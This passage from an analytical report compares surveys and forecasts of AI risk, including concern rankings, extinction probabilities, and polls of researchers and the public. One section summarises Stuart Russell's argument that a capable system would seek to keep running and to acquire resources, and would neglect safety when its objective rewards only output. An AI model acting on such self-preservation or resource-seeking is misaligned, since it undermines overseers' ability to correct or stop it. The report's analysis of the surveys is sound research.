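The risks most often chosen as concerns were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities also ranked among the five most severe risks, along with competitive dynamics and false information. Overreliance, in which people trust AI systems too much or become dependent on them, had the largest reported gap between the two rankings. It came eighth by concern but twentieth by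 severity.

So experts who had scored severity on a detailed scale still chose their main concerns on a somewhat different basis. This may be partly because everyone chose top concerns, while only people with relevant expertise estimated severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have been especially salient, or that the experts cared about harms the severity scale did not fully capture.

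The experts' written reasons support the second suggestion. One person chose biased systems, misinformation and fraud because they were already happening. Another picked risks by "probability and magnitude of harm", which is close to expected harm. A third left out some highly probable risks, such as data leaks, because they thought institutions would probably deal with them, and chose overreliance partly because its effects would be hard to reverse. A fourth chose the loss of human agency because they expected it to be neglected. The researchers selected these comments for publication, so the comments don't show how common each reason was, only that "concern" can include reversibility and neglect as well as likelihood and severity. Machine learning authors may well have used the word just as loosely in 2023.

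### Who was on the panel

Unlike the authors AI Impacts surveyed, who needed no background in AI risk, Delphi panelists needed at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 panelists, 269 met the work requirement.

The panel isn't a sample of AI safety researchers either. MIT's web page on the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, mentions risk managers from banks and other large companies, government policymakers, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. About 46% of the panel claimed expertise in misalignment, 37% in discrimination and 57% in governance failures. Only nine people said they worked for a frontier AI company.

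These people may be more worried than AI researchers in general. Saeri and colleagues recruited them through direct invitations, recommendations from colleagues and a public self-nomination form, and asked them to estimate the severity of risks in their own specialities. The team says that self-selection and specialisation may both have inflated the estimates. It also notes that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) do.

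Any difference between the Delphi results and the AI Impacts ranking could therefore come from who answered as much as from the question. The timing also differs, since the Delphi experts answered in late 2025 about the next five years and the machine learning authors answered in October 2023 about the next thirty. A fair way to test what the authors meant by concern would be to ask the same authors about both likelihood and severity.

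### Forecasts of defined events

Researchers can also separate likelihood from severity by defining the harm in advance and asking only how likely it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports such forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, collected between May 19 and June 10, 2026. For several questions, forecasters considered a world of slow AI progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a world of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

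The most severe outcome was an AI-related catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive, or over 800 million people today. The table gives the median expert's probabilities.

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of this by the end of 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster put it at 70%, and members of the public put it at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

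These real forecasts show the same pattern as the invented example. At its threshold of 50 deaths, the smaller event contributes about 31 expected deaths by 2050 (0.62 × 50). The mass-death catastrophe contributes about 8 million even if AI progress is slow (0.01 × 800 million). The smaller event would therefore rank far above the catastrophe by likelihood but far below it by expected deaths. An estimate of how likely an AI disaster is can be useful only if it specifies how large the disaster has to be.

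The smaller event also helps in judging the Delphi probabilities. The median expert gives a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031 if it happens by 2050. Multiplying this by the 62% chance that it happens by 2050 gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. That is below the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, although the Delphi threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. The questions differ, because the institute asked about a single event, while the Delphi experts could count losses that build up over several years, as well as harm to democracy or privacy. Still, the comparison suggests that many of the catastrophes the Delphi experts had in mind were financial or political, or that the panel was considerably more pessimistic, or both.

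Cybercrime is already happening, so the institute asked how much it would cost in future. Americans and others reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. With slow AI progress, the median expert expects reported losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. With rapid progress, the figures are $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance that the 2031 losses reach $93 billion or more. Many forecasters expected deepfakes and personalised messages to increase fraud, so these losses include part of the harm that people worry false information will cause.

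The forecasts also show how easily a financial loss could pass the Delphi threshold. Even with slow progress, the forecast losses for the three years total $106 billion, although AI would cause only some of that. AI Impacts could have asked about false information in the same way, for example by having researchers forecast the cost of AI-assisted fraud instead of rating their concern about deepfakes.

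Forecasters estimated how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are currently classified as authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. The median expert expects about the same number in 2040 if no particular speed of AI progress is assumed. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Those who expected higher totals argued that rapid progress would give governments stronger tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

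This forecast measures something different from the authoritarian scenario in the 2023 ESPAI. A dictator already in power can use AI to tighten control without changing the forecast total, and a democracy can collapse for reasons unrelated to AI. The forecast is better evidence about the danger to today's large democracies, while the ESPAI concern rating covers people already living under dictatorships.

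### The case for ratings

The main argument for using a four-point concern scale over these alternatives is that people handle very small probabilities badly, and they can give a rating without stating one. Few people have a feel for the difference between a 5% chance and a 0.5% chance, but it changes a calculation of expected harm by a factor of ten.

A small error in a probability changes expected harm most for the scenarios with the worst outcomes. If the invented respondent should have given loss of control 0.5% instead of 5%, the expected harm from it falls from 50 units to 5, below the 9.5 for misinformation. The same 4.5-point error in the 95% for misinformation would change that scenario's expected harm by less than half a unit.

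Real estimates of rare disasters vary about this much. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study in which superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%, more than twelve times as much. At least one of these groups must be badly wrong. Such answers can also be less precise than they look. One Delphi expert noticed that they had lowered their own estimate by about five points to account for mitigations, and wondered how much of that change came from a habit of choosing round numbers. A question's wording can also change the probabilities people give.

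Concern ratings also cover harms that are difficult to define as events. A respondent can say how concerned they are about people spending less time with one another without first deciding at what point this becomes a catastrophe. The Delphi study included risks to the welfare of AI systems, but its severity scale did not cover harm to an AI system. The experts interpreted the question so differently that Saeri and colleagues left the answers out of their main charts.

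These are good reasons to collect ratings, but someone who rates loss of control still has to decide whether a remote chance of disaster deserves "a little" or "extreme" concern. The rating doesn't show how they decided, and nobody can later check whether they were right. In contrast, the FBI's reported losses for 2026 will show how accurate the cybercrime forecasts were.

A compromise would be to ask for likelihood and severity on two short verbal scales. AI Impacts already used verbal bands for likelihood when it asked the 2023 respondents whether AI systems in 2028 would be able to explain their decisions, with choices from "very unlikely (<10%)" to "very likely (>90%)". Such bands would work well for misinformation or inequality. Loss of control would need finer steps at the bottom, since respondents who think the chance is 5% and those who think it is 0.005% would both have to choose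 "very unlikely".

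## The probabilities the same surveys gave for extinction and loss of control

Since 2022, AI Impacts has also asked respondents for the probability of an extinction-level outcome. It worded the question in different ways and gave each person one version, partly to learn how much the wording matters.

The general question is how likely future AI advances are to cause an extinction-level outcome by any route, including a virus that terrorists design with AI or a system that escapes its owners' control. It is less clear whether the question covers a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, because the wording refers to the disempowerment of "the human species", and a dictator is human. The loss-of-control question covers only outcomes that result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023, AI Impacts added the hundred-year question, which is the general question with "within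 the next 100 years" at the end.

| Year and question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, general | 149 | 5% | – | under half |
| 2022, loss of control | 162 | 10% | – | about half or more |
| 2023, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2023, loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 2023, hundred-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| 2024, general | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
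| 2024, all three together | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

Grace and colleagues plot the 2022 means in a chart without giving figures, and the last column for that year is inferred from the medians. In one passage they describe the 2023 shares as people who gave more than 10%, but the wording in their abstract, "at least 10%", must be correct. If 51% had given more than 10% for loss of control, the median would have been above 10%, but it was 10%.

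Portfolio points out that the median answer to the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024. A small change of opinion can produce that jump, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median moves from 5% to 10% once half of them give 10% or more. Across the three 2023 questions, weighted by number of respondents, about 46.5% of respondents gave at least 10% and the mean was 16.6%. In 2024, 51% gave at least 10% and the mean was 18.2%. Assuming a similar mix of questions in both years, the share rose by four or five points and the mean by less than two.

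The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers, so the means don't describe a typical researcher. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave a probability of 25% or more. If those who answered below 10% averaged 2.5%, and those between 10% and 25% averaged 14%, the highest group must have averaged about 52% to bring the overall mean to 18.2%. That group would then account for roughly three quarters of the mean.

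In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania puts the quartiles of the 2024 answers at 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One reader replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify very similar policies, since society should want to cut either by a few orders of magnitude. The reply is fair for those two numbers, but a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, and the case for costly precautions weakens as the probability approaches zero.

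### Why the narrower question got the higher answer

In 2022, the median probability was 10% for an extinction-level outcome resulting from loss of control of AI, but only 5% for one resulting from any AI cause. The second category includes the first, so a consistent person can't think the first is more likely. Different people answered the two questions, however, so no individual contradicted themselves.

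AI Impacts offers two possible explanations. The first is that the random groups were small, so the more worried people may have landed in the loss-of-control group by chance. The second is the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. For example, people may find "a faulty heater causes a factory fire" more believable than "a factory has a fire", even though the second is true whenever the first is.

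Noise could easily have produced the 2022 result. If half of all researchers would give at least 10% to either question, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of this size is

1.96 × √(0.25/149 + 0.25/162) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. Medians of 5% and 10% don't need a difference anywhere near that large. Shares of 49% and 51% would be enough, so the 2022 medians on their own were hardly evidence of an anomaly.

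The 2023 groups were much larger, but the medians were unchanged. On the loss of control question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% on the general question. The four-point gap is just inside its margin of error of 4.7 points, so these shares alone do not rule out chance.

The means are more informative. The loss-of-control mean was 3.2 points higher, and the margin of error on that gap depends on how widely the answers varied. If the standard deviation was 25 points, which is plausible for answers like these, the margin is about 2.3 points. The widest spread consistent with the published means and shares would raise it to about 3.2, but that would require about half the respondents to have answered exactly 0% and roughly one in seven to have answered 100%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the 2023 gap, though it was a good one for the 2022 gap.

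The representativeness heuristic fits the direction of the gap, but extra detail doesn't always raise people's estimates. Adding a hundred-year time limit to the question lowered the share giving at least 10% from 47% to 41%, a fall larger than its 4.6-point margin of error. If the heuristic is at work, it probably depends on details that help people imagine how the disaster would happen, such as a cause ("human inability to control" AI) rather than a deadline ("within the next 100 years").

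Two other explanations fit the same pattern. Some people may have struggled to think of any way AI could cause extinction when they answered the general question, and the loss-of-control question may have reminded them of one. Others may have misread the loss-of-control question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI. Someone who gives loss of control a 20% chance, and extinction a 40% chance once control is lost, should answer 8% (0.2 × 0.4) but might write 40%.

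AI Impacts could separate these explanations by asking about another named cause, such as misuse. If people also gave extinction through misuse a higher probability than extinction from any AI cause, the effect would come from naming a cause and have little to do with loss of control in particular. AI Impacts could also show each person both existing questions side by side, to see how many still give inconsistent answers when they can compare them.

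### The long-run value of HLMI

Every respondent in 2023 was also asked the older question about the probabilities of five long-run outcomes of HLMI. It received 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023.

| Long-run impact on humanity | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
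| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5% while the mean fell from 14% to 9%, because fewer people gave high answers. The share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, which is too large a drop for chance to explain. AI Impacts puts the 2016 mean at 9% as well, so the 2022 figure is unusual and the drop isn't part of a steady decline in worry. AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions in 2023 and invited authors from more venues, which may explain some of the drop.

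Grace and colleagues report that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. But a quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

Experience made only a modest difference. In 2023, 58% of all respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 56% of those with over 10,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

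Grace and colleagues consider these answers close to those on extinction, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined were extinction-level. The medians support this, but the means fit less well. The 2023 mean was 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for an extinction-level outcome from any AI cause. If anything, the first figure should be the higher of the two, because respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that such machines will exist, and because "extremely bad" also covers disasters short of extinction.

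The question format is a likely reason for the gap. Someone who has to divide 100% among five outcomes may give the worst one whatever is left over, while someone asked about extinction alone can enter any number from 0 to 100. Some respondents may also have considered permanent disempowerment only "bad on balance", for instance if they pictured AI systems running the world while people lived comfortably. Differences between respondents can't explain the gap, because the people who answered the general extinction question had also answered the one about HLMI.

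### Small probabilities and the wording of questions

Scientific American objected to how AI Impacts framed the extinction question. The results give this objection some support, because respondents' mean estimate was considerably lower when extinction was only an example attached to one of five outcomes than when it was the whole subject of the question. But the lower mean was still 9%, so the framing can't account for all of the concern.

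Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect when they asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI in different ways. According to Grace and colleagues, people gave much lower estimates when they saw example odds of other unlikely events, and the answers under different wordings differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, or a factor of nearly a million. A millionfold reduction from 5% would give a chance of 1 in 20 million.

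Example odds probably lower people's estimates because most people have little practice with tiny probabilities. Someone who thinks it "very unlikely" that AI will cause human extinction, and has to write a percentage, may put down 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero. But 1% looks large next to the known odds of other unlikely events. The experiment doesn't show that the lower answers were more accurate, since seeing a list of very small numbers may pull an estimate down too far.

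Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their own respondents, but argue that AI researchers may be less susceptible because they know the subject and have quantitative training. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with unlikely events, gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If unfamiliarity were inflating the answers, these respondents should have given lower ones.

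The second argument is weak because researchers choose how much to think about AI risk. Those who already find extinction plausible have more reason to read about it, so prior worry could explain the pattern even if practice does lower estimates.

Quantitative training hasn't protected these researchers from other framing effects either. In 2023, some respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible by fixed years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. This twofold difference is far smaller than a factor of a million, but dates a few decades away are also much easier to think about than the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

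None of the three extinction questions included example odds, so comparing them can't show how much such examples would change researchers' answers. AI Impacts could test this by showing example odds to a random half of respondents in its next survey. Until then, the 5% and 10% medians are weak evidence that the probability of the danger is anywhere near those numbers, though they are good evidence that many researchers don't dismiss it.

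### Russell's problem

AI Impacts also showed some respondents an argument that underlies many fears about misalignment, the one behind Stuart Russell's King Midas comparison. Russell argues that a system can make high-quality decisions, meaning ones that score well on its own objective, but that this objective may not match human values, which are very hard to specify. He adds that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep running and to acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

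The mathematical part concerns everything the objective leaves out. Suppose the world has *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. A system that optimises the objective will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a factory system might divide 100 units of effort between output and safety:

output + safety = 100

If developers reward an AI system only for output, its best plan is to produce 100 units of output and none of safety, because safety uses effort that could go to output. This is true even if the system has no wish to hurt anyone.

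After reading the argument, respondents rated the problem's importance, the value of working on it today, and its difficulty. The share calling it one of the most important problems in the field fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2023, and the share who thought it unimportant or not a real problem fell from 18% to 14%. More people chose the answers in between, "moderately important" and "very important".

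Support for working on the problem today grew between the two surveys. In 2022, 40% of respondents thought this work was less valuable than work on other AI problems, and 27% thought it was more valuable. In 2023, the shares were almost equal, at 30% and 31%. In both years, 57% thought the problem was harder than other AI problems.

These answers measure how important researchers consider a problem, not how likely they think a disaster is. A researcher could call Russell's problem very important because badly chosen objectives already make ordinary products worse, and still give extinction a 0.1% chance. Another could think the problem is likely to end in catastrophe but prefer to work on something else because nobody yet knows how to make progress on it.

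### Why a low rank is compatible with these probabilities

The wrong-goals scenarios are in the lower half of the concern ranking, although the median researcher gave loss of control a 10% chance of causing an extinction-level outcome. These results are compatible because a scenario's rank depends on the other entries in the list. If exactly the researchers who gave loss of control at least a 10% chance of such an outcome in 2023 had chosen "substantial" or "extreme" concern for wrongly set goals, that scenario's combined share would have been 51%, still 20 points behind inequality in fifth place.

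Portfolio reports that, in the 2024 results, 46% and 43% of respondents rated the two wrong-goals scenarios a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for false information. 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an extinction-level outcome. The wrong-goals scenarios therefore rank low because researchers are divided about them but largely agree about false information.

The questions also cover different periods and causes. The general and loss-of-control questions have no deadline, while the scenarios have a thirty-year limit. A respondent could also answer 10% to the general question because they fear engineered viruses, without being particularly worried about AI with the wrong goals.

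The similar shares also don't prove that the same people gave both answers. Nearly all of the 46% could be among the respondents who gave extinction a probability below 10%. Checking this requires a cross-tabulation, which counts how many people gave each combination of answers to the two questions.

The 2023 data make such a table possible, because all respondents received the question about HLMI and 1,345 of them also rated the scenarios. If AI Impacts assigned the scenarios and the extinction questions independently, about 640 of those 1,345 also answered the general question and about 320 answered the one on loss of control. The second group is small, so a share near one half would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, but the group is large enough to detect a strong relationship.

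The most useful table would show which scenario ratings go with high extinction probabilities. If people who gave a high probability on the general question were unusually concerned mainly about wrong goals, they were probably thinking of misalignment. If they were more unusually concerned about dangerous groups or authoritarian rulers, their answers to the general question would reflect a good deal of fear of misuse. The loss-of-control answers would provide a check, because they should correlate more strongly with the wrong-goals ratings than with the others.

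Some respondents will worry about everything, which would make all eleven ratings rise with the extinction probability. An analyst could allow for this by comparing each person's wrong-goals rating with their average across the list. Someone who rates wrong goals "extreme" and most other scenarios "a little" gives much clearer evidence of what drives their fear than someone who rates all eleven "extreme".

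In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the general question to 241 language models from 33 developers and compared their answers with the public answers of the 1,321 researchers. Kauk warns that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls, so they can't serve as an independent check on the researchers' answers. Linking the researchers' extinction probabilities to their own concern ratings would reveal more about what they fear, and it would not require a new survey.

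## How other surveys of AI researchers and the public rank the same risks

The ranking of risks in the 2023 ESPAI could depend on its eleven scenario descriptions, its four-point scale or who answered. Other teams have since asked researchers and the public related questions. False information usually ranks first when people choose risks from a list. The rest of the ESPAI ranking is harder to check because few surveys ask separately about engineered weapons, authoritarian rulers or AI systems with the wrong goals.

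### False information on other lists

In 2024, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The experts lived in the United States and had published or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. To recruit the experts, Pew emailed 7,933 people, of whom about 13% took part, close to the 15% response rate for the 2023 ESPAI.

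Respondents rated their concern about seven problems on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The table shows the share who were "very" or "extremely" concerned about each.

| Problem | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| People using AI to impersonate others | 65% | 78% |
| AI misusing personal information | 59% | 70% |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
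| People not understanding what AI can do | 52% | 58% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Job loss | 25% | 56% |

Experts are most concerned about inaccurate information and least concerned about job loss, whichever threshold of concern is used. For inaccurate information, 35% are "extremely" concerned and 92% are at least "somewhat" concerned. For job loss, the figures are 7% and 60%.

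The top item, "people getting inaccurate information from AI", doesn't quite match the top item in the ESPAI. It could describe a chatbot that gets a date wrong, whereas AI Impacts gave deepfakes as the example for its item. Impersonation, which came second among the experts, is closer to deepfakes.

Pew's broader sample also helps answer an objection to the ESPAI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Pew invited people from both, as well as from business and policy conferences, and inaccurate information still ranked first among the risks.

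A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more researchers than the ESPAI did but got a lower response rate. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written recent AI preprints, without offering payment (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3%. Nonresponse could therefore distort these results more than those of the ESPAI.

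The researchers ticked ways AI could harm people's lives on a list the team took from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. The most common answers were misinformation (77%), use of personal data without consent (65%), cybercrime (59%) and less social interaction (47%) (Tech Brew, 2025). *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) lists among its main findings that the British public had chosen the same top three. Ticking a box only means that someone thinks a harm could happen, so the 77% is weaker evidence of concern than Pew's 70%.

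### Researchers and the public

Grace and colleagues compare their 86% figure for concern about false information with two American polls from 2023. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, 85% were concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes, the highest share for any item on the list. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered voters, about 80% considered AI misinformation an important concern. Researchers and the public seem to have very similar levels of concern, although "concerned" may be a lower bar than "substantial concern".

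Pew's figures allow a better comparison because both groups answered the same question on the same scale. The experts were four points more concerned than the public about inaccurate information and 13 points less concerned about impersonation. These figures don't show that researchers are generally more worried about false information than other people.

AI researchers are much more hopeful than the public about AI's benefits. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI equalled or outweighed the risks, compared with 57% of the British public.

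More experience with AI doesn't always go with less concern. Grace and colleagues note that the third of voters in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll who had tried AI were generally less concerned than the rest. But AI researchers, who have far more experience, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

O'Donovan and colleagues see the agreement about harms as a good basis for dialogue between researchers and the public. The agreement also suggests that researchers don't need their technical expertise to rank false information first. They may be responding to the same news about deepfakes as everyone else. Their concern could still be right, but the 86% would then be less informative as an expert judgement.

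### Severity in the questions about jobs

Concern about jobs varies much more between surveys. Grace and colleagues compare their own result with three polls from 2023.

| Survey | Effect on work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI reduces the total number of jobs | 75% expected it |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Mass unemployment | 68% concerned |
| YouGov | Replacement of jobs | 50% concerned |
| ESPAI | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% concerned |

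Their suggestion that extreme scenarios draw less concern because they seem less likely fits the top and bottom rows, but not the middle two. "Mass unemployment" sounds worse than "replacement of jobs", yet it drew 18 points more concern. Gallup also asked what people expected, and someone can expect fewer jobs without worrying much about it.

Severity can also raise concern, since a worse outcome would do more harm. Questions about what people expect to happen largely avoid this complication.

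King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) describes a British survey in which seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic impact and six in ten thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. Half expected something worse than a normal recession, but only one in five expected civil unrest.

But nearly six in ten also agreed with a prediction by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. This drastic claim drew almost as much agreement as the much milder one about net job losses. The word "could" probably raised agreement, since people accept more easily that something might happen than that it will.

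Only 25% of Pew's experts were extremely or very concerned about "job loss", compared with 47% of ESPAI respondents who were concerned about economic powerlessness. If describing a more severe outcome only lowered concern, Pew's milder wording should have drawn more concern than the ESPAI's. The response scales account for some of the difference, because Pew's "somewhat concerned" has no exact equivalent in the ESPAI. Counting those answers would raise Pew's figure to 60%.

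The experts may also think that job losses need not leave people worse off. About 39% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, but 69% expected AI to be good for the economy. Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs and 22% expected AI to be good for the economy. An expert who thinks growth will make up for lost jobs has little reason to worry about "job loss", but "economically powerless" describes a future in which growth has not made up for those losses.

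The 47% therefore doesn't measure researchers' concern about jobs in general. Pew's comparison is more reliable because it asked experts and the public identically worded questions. It found that experts are much less worried than the public about losing jobs to AI.

### Worries in researchers' own words

The UCL team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and received 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. The team then revised the scheme to 51 categories and assigned each answer up to three.

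Malicious use ranked first among the worries, with only 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth with 3.4%, behind alignment and control (4.0%), power concentration (3.9%) and inequality (3.8%).

O'Donovan and colleagues present the last figure as a corrective to the attention AI safety researchers give to long-term, speculative risks. Karanam, a member of the team, goes further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not".

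The result is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but it doesn't show how many take it seriously. The question let respondents name only one worry, so someone who feared misinformation most and extinction almost as much would add nothing to the figure for existential risk. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the extinction probabilities in the 2023 ESPAI.

The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. "Misinformation" is one large category, while fears about very powerful AI are spread over several small ones, so the table combines related categories. The combined totals are upper limits because one answer could count in two categories.

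| Broad worry | Categories combined | Share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful use | malicious use, misuse, fraud | 21.4% |
| Power and inequality | power concentration, inequality, profit-driven development, tech companies | 13.0% |
| False information | misinformation, manipulation, low-quality content, inability to tell AI from people | 12.5% |
| Powerful AI | alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, disempowerment | 10.4% |
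| Jobs | impact on jobs | 7.1% |

Double counting is probably modest, because O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and the separate shares of those four categories add up to 26.8%.

When categories are counted separately, misinformation leads existential risk by 8.8% to 3.4%. When related categories are grouped, false information leads powerful AI by only about two points. Other groupings are possible, and some answers under "advanced AI" hardly express a worry at all. Even with an open question, a list of categories still influences the results, because the researchers who sort the answers write one afterwards.

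The share of researchers who express concern about inequality can depend heavily on whether the question mentions it. A large majority of the same researchers agreed that AI would harm some members of the public more than others and benefit some more than others, but fewer than one in 25 named inequality as their main worry. The 71% for inequality in the ESPAI likewise came from people who had just read a description of it.

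Some of the disagreement about misaligned AI also comes from different expectations about what AI will be able to do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and 51% of the UCL respondents thought it inevitable. About 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI inevitable. Those who didn't think it inevitable were far more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%).

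AI industry leaders answer almost the same open question very differently. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that when its journalists privately ask AI leaders which risk worries them most, almost all name a pathogen that spreads too widely and quickly to stop. Axios adds that this scenario isn't likely, so the leaders seem to be choosing by severity.

The UCL categories don't include pathogens. Anyone who named one would presumably be counted under malicious use, so the share is at most 10.6%. The company leaders and the researchers answered about two years apart, and Axios doesn't report how many people it asked. Even so, the gap between "almost all" and about one in ten is too large to attribute to the wording of the question, so leaders of AI companies and ordinary researchers probably do have different fears.

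### Misuse and misalignment

The publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026, to choose the biggest AI risk of the next ten years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 37.9% chose human misuse, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, including concentrated power, economic disruption and weaker institutions. A further 20.4% chose misalignment.

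Cybernews's sample of 103 people is small and non-random. Even with a random sample of that size, the ten-point gap between misuse and structural effects would be within the margin of error of about 16 points. Misuse leads misalignment by 17.5 points, slightly more than the margin of about 14 points for that gap. At most, the poll suggests that researchers rank misuse above misalignment.

Playtech notes that by the time of the poll, warnings from current and former employees of AI companies had revived fears that advanced systems might escape control. Misalignment still came third, and without an earlier poll that used the same question, nobody can tell whether it had become a more common answer.

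The same people took loss of control more seriously than their choices of biggest risk suggest. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Some may have been thinking of misuse, but even if only half had misalignment in mind, more respondents considered it a plausible danger than chose it as the biggest one. Karanam also overlooks this difference between finding a risk plausible and ranking it first.

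Pew didn't include loss of control among its seven problems. It asked instead how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" over the next twenty years. Among the experts, 20% considered this extremely or very likely and 30% somewhat likely. The public was more pessimistic, with 35% considering it extremely or very likely. "Major harm" could mean anything from a series of fatal accidents to extinction, and Pew didn't specify a cause, so these answers don't show where respondents would rank misalignment.

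In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked language-technology researchers whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part, about 5%. The statement covered only decisions made by AI systems, which excludes cases such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus, and it included no other risk for comparison. The result is early evidence that a sizeable minority of researchers took such a catastrophe seriously, but it doesn't support any ranking of risks.

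### Which parts of the ranking recur

The table shows the 2023 ESPAI alongside the three later surveys of researchers. Each column measures something different, so results can be safely compared only within a column.

| Risk | ESPAI, substantial or extreme concern | Pew experts, extremely or very concerned | UCL, main worry in own words | Cybernews, biggest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% | 70% | 8.8% | part of misuse |
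| Weapons | 73% | not on the list | part of malicious use | part of misuse (37.9%) |
| Authoritarian control | 73% | not on the list | no category | no separate option |
| Inequality | 71% | not on the list | 3.8% | no separate option |
| Jobs | 47% | 25% | 7.1% | part of structural effects (28.2%) |
| Wrong goals | 33–71% | not on the list | 4.0% | 20.4% |

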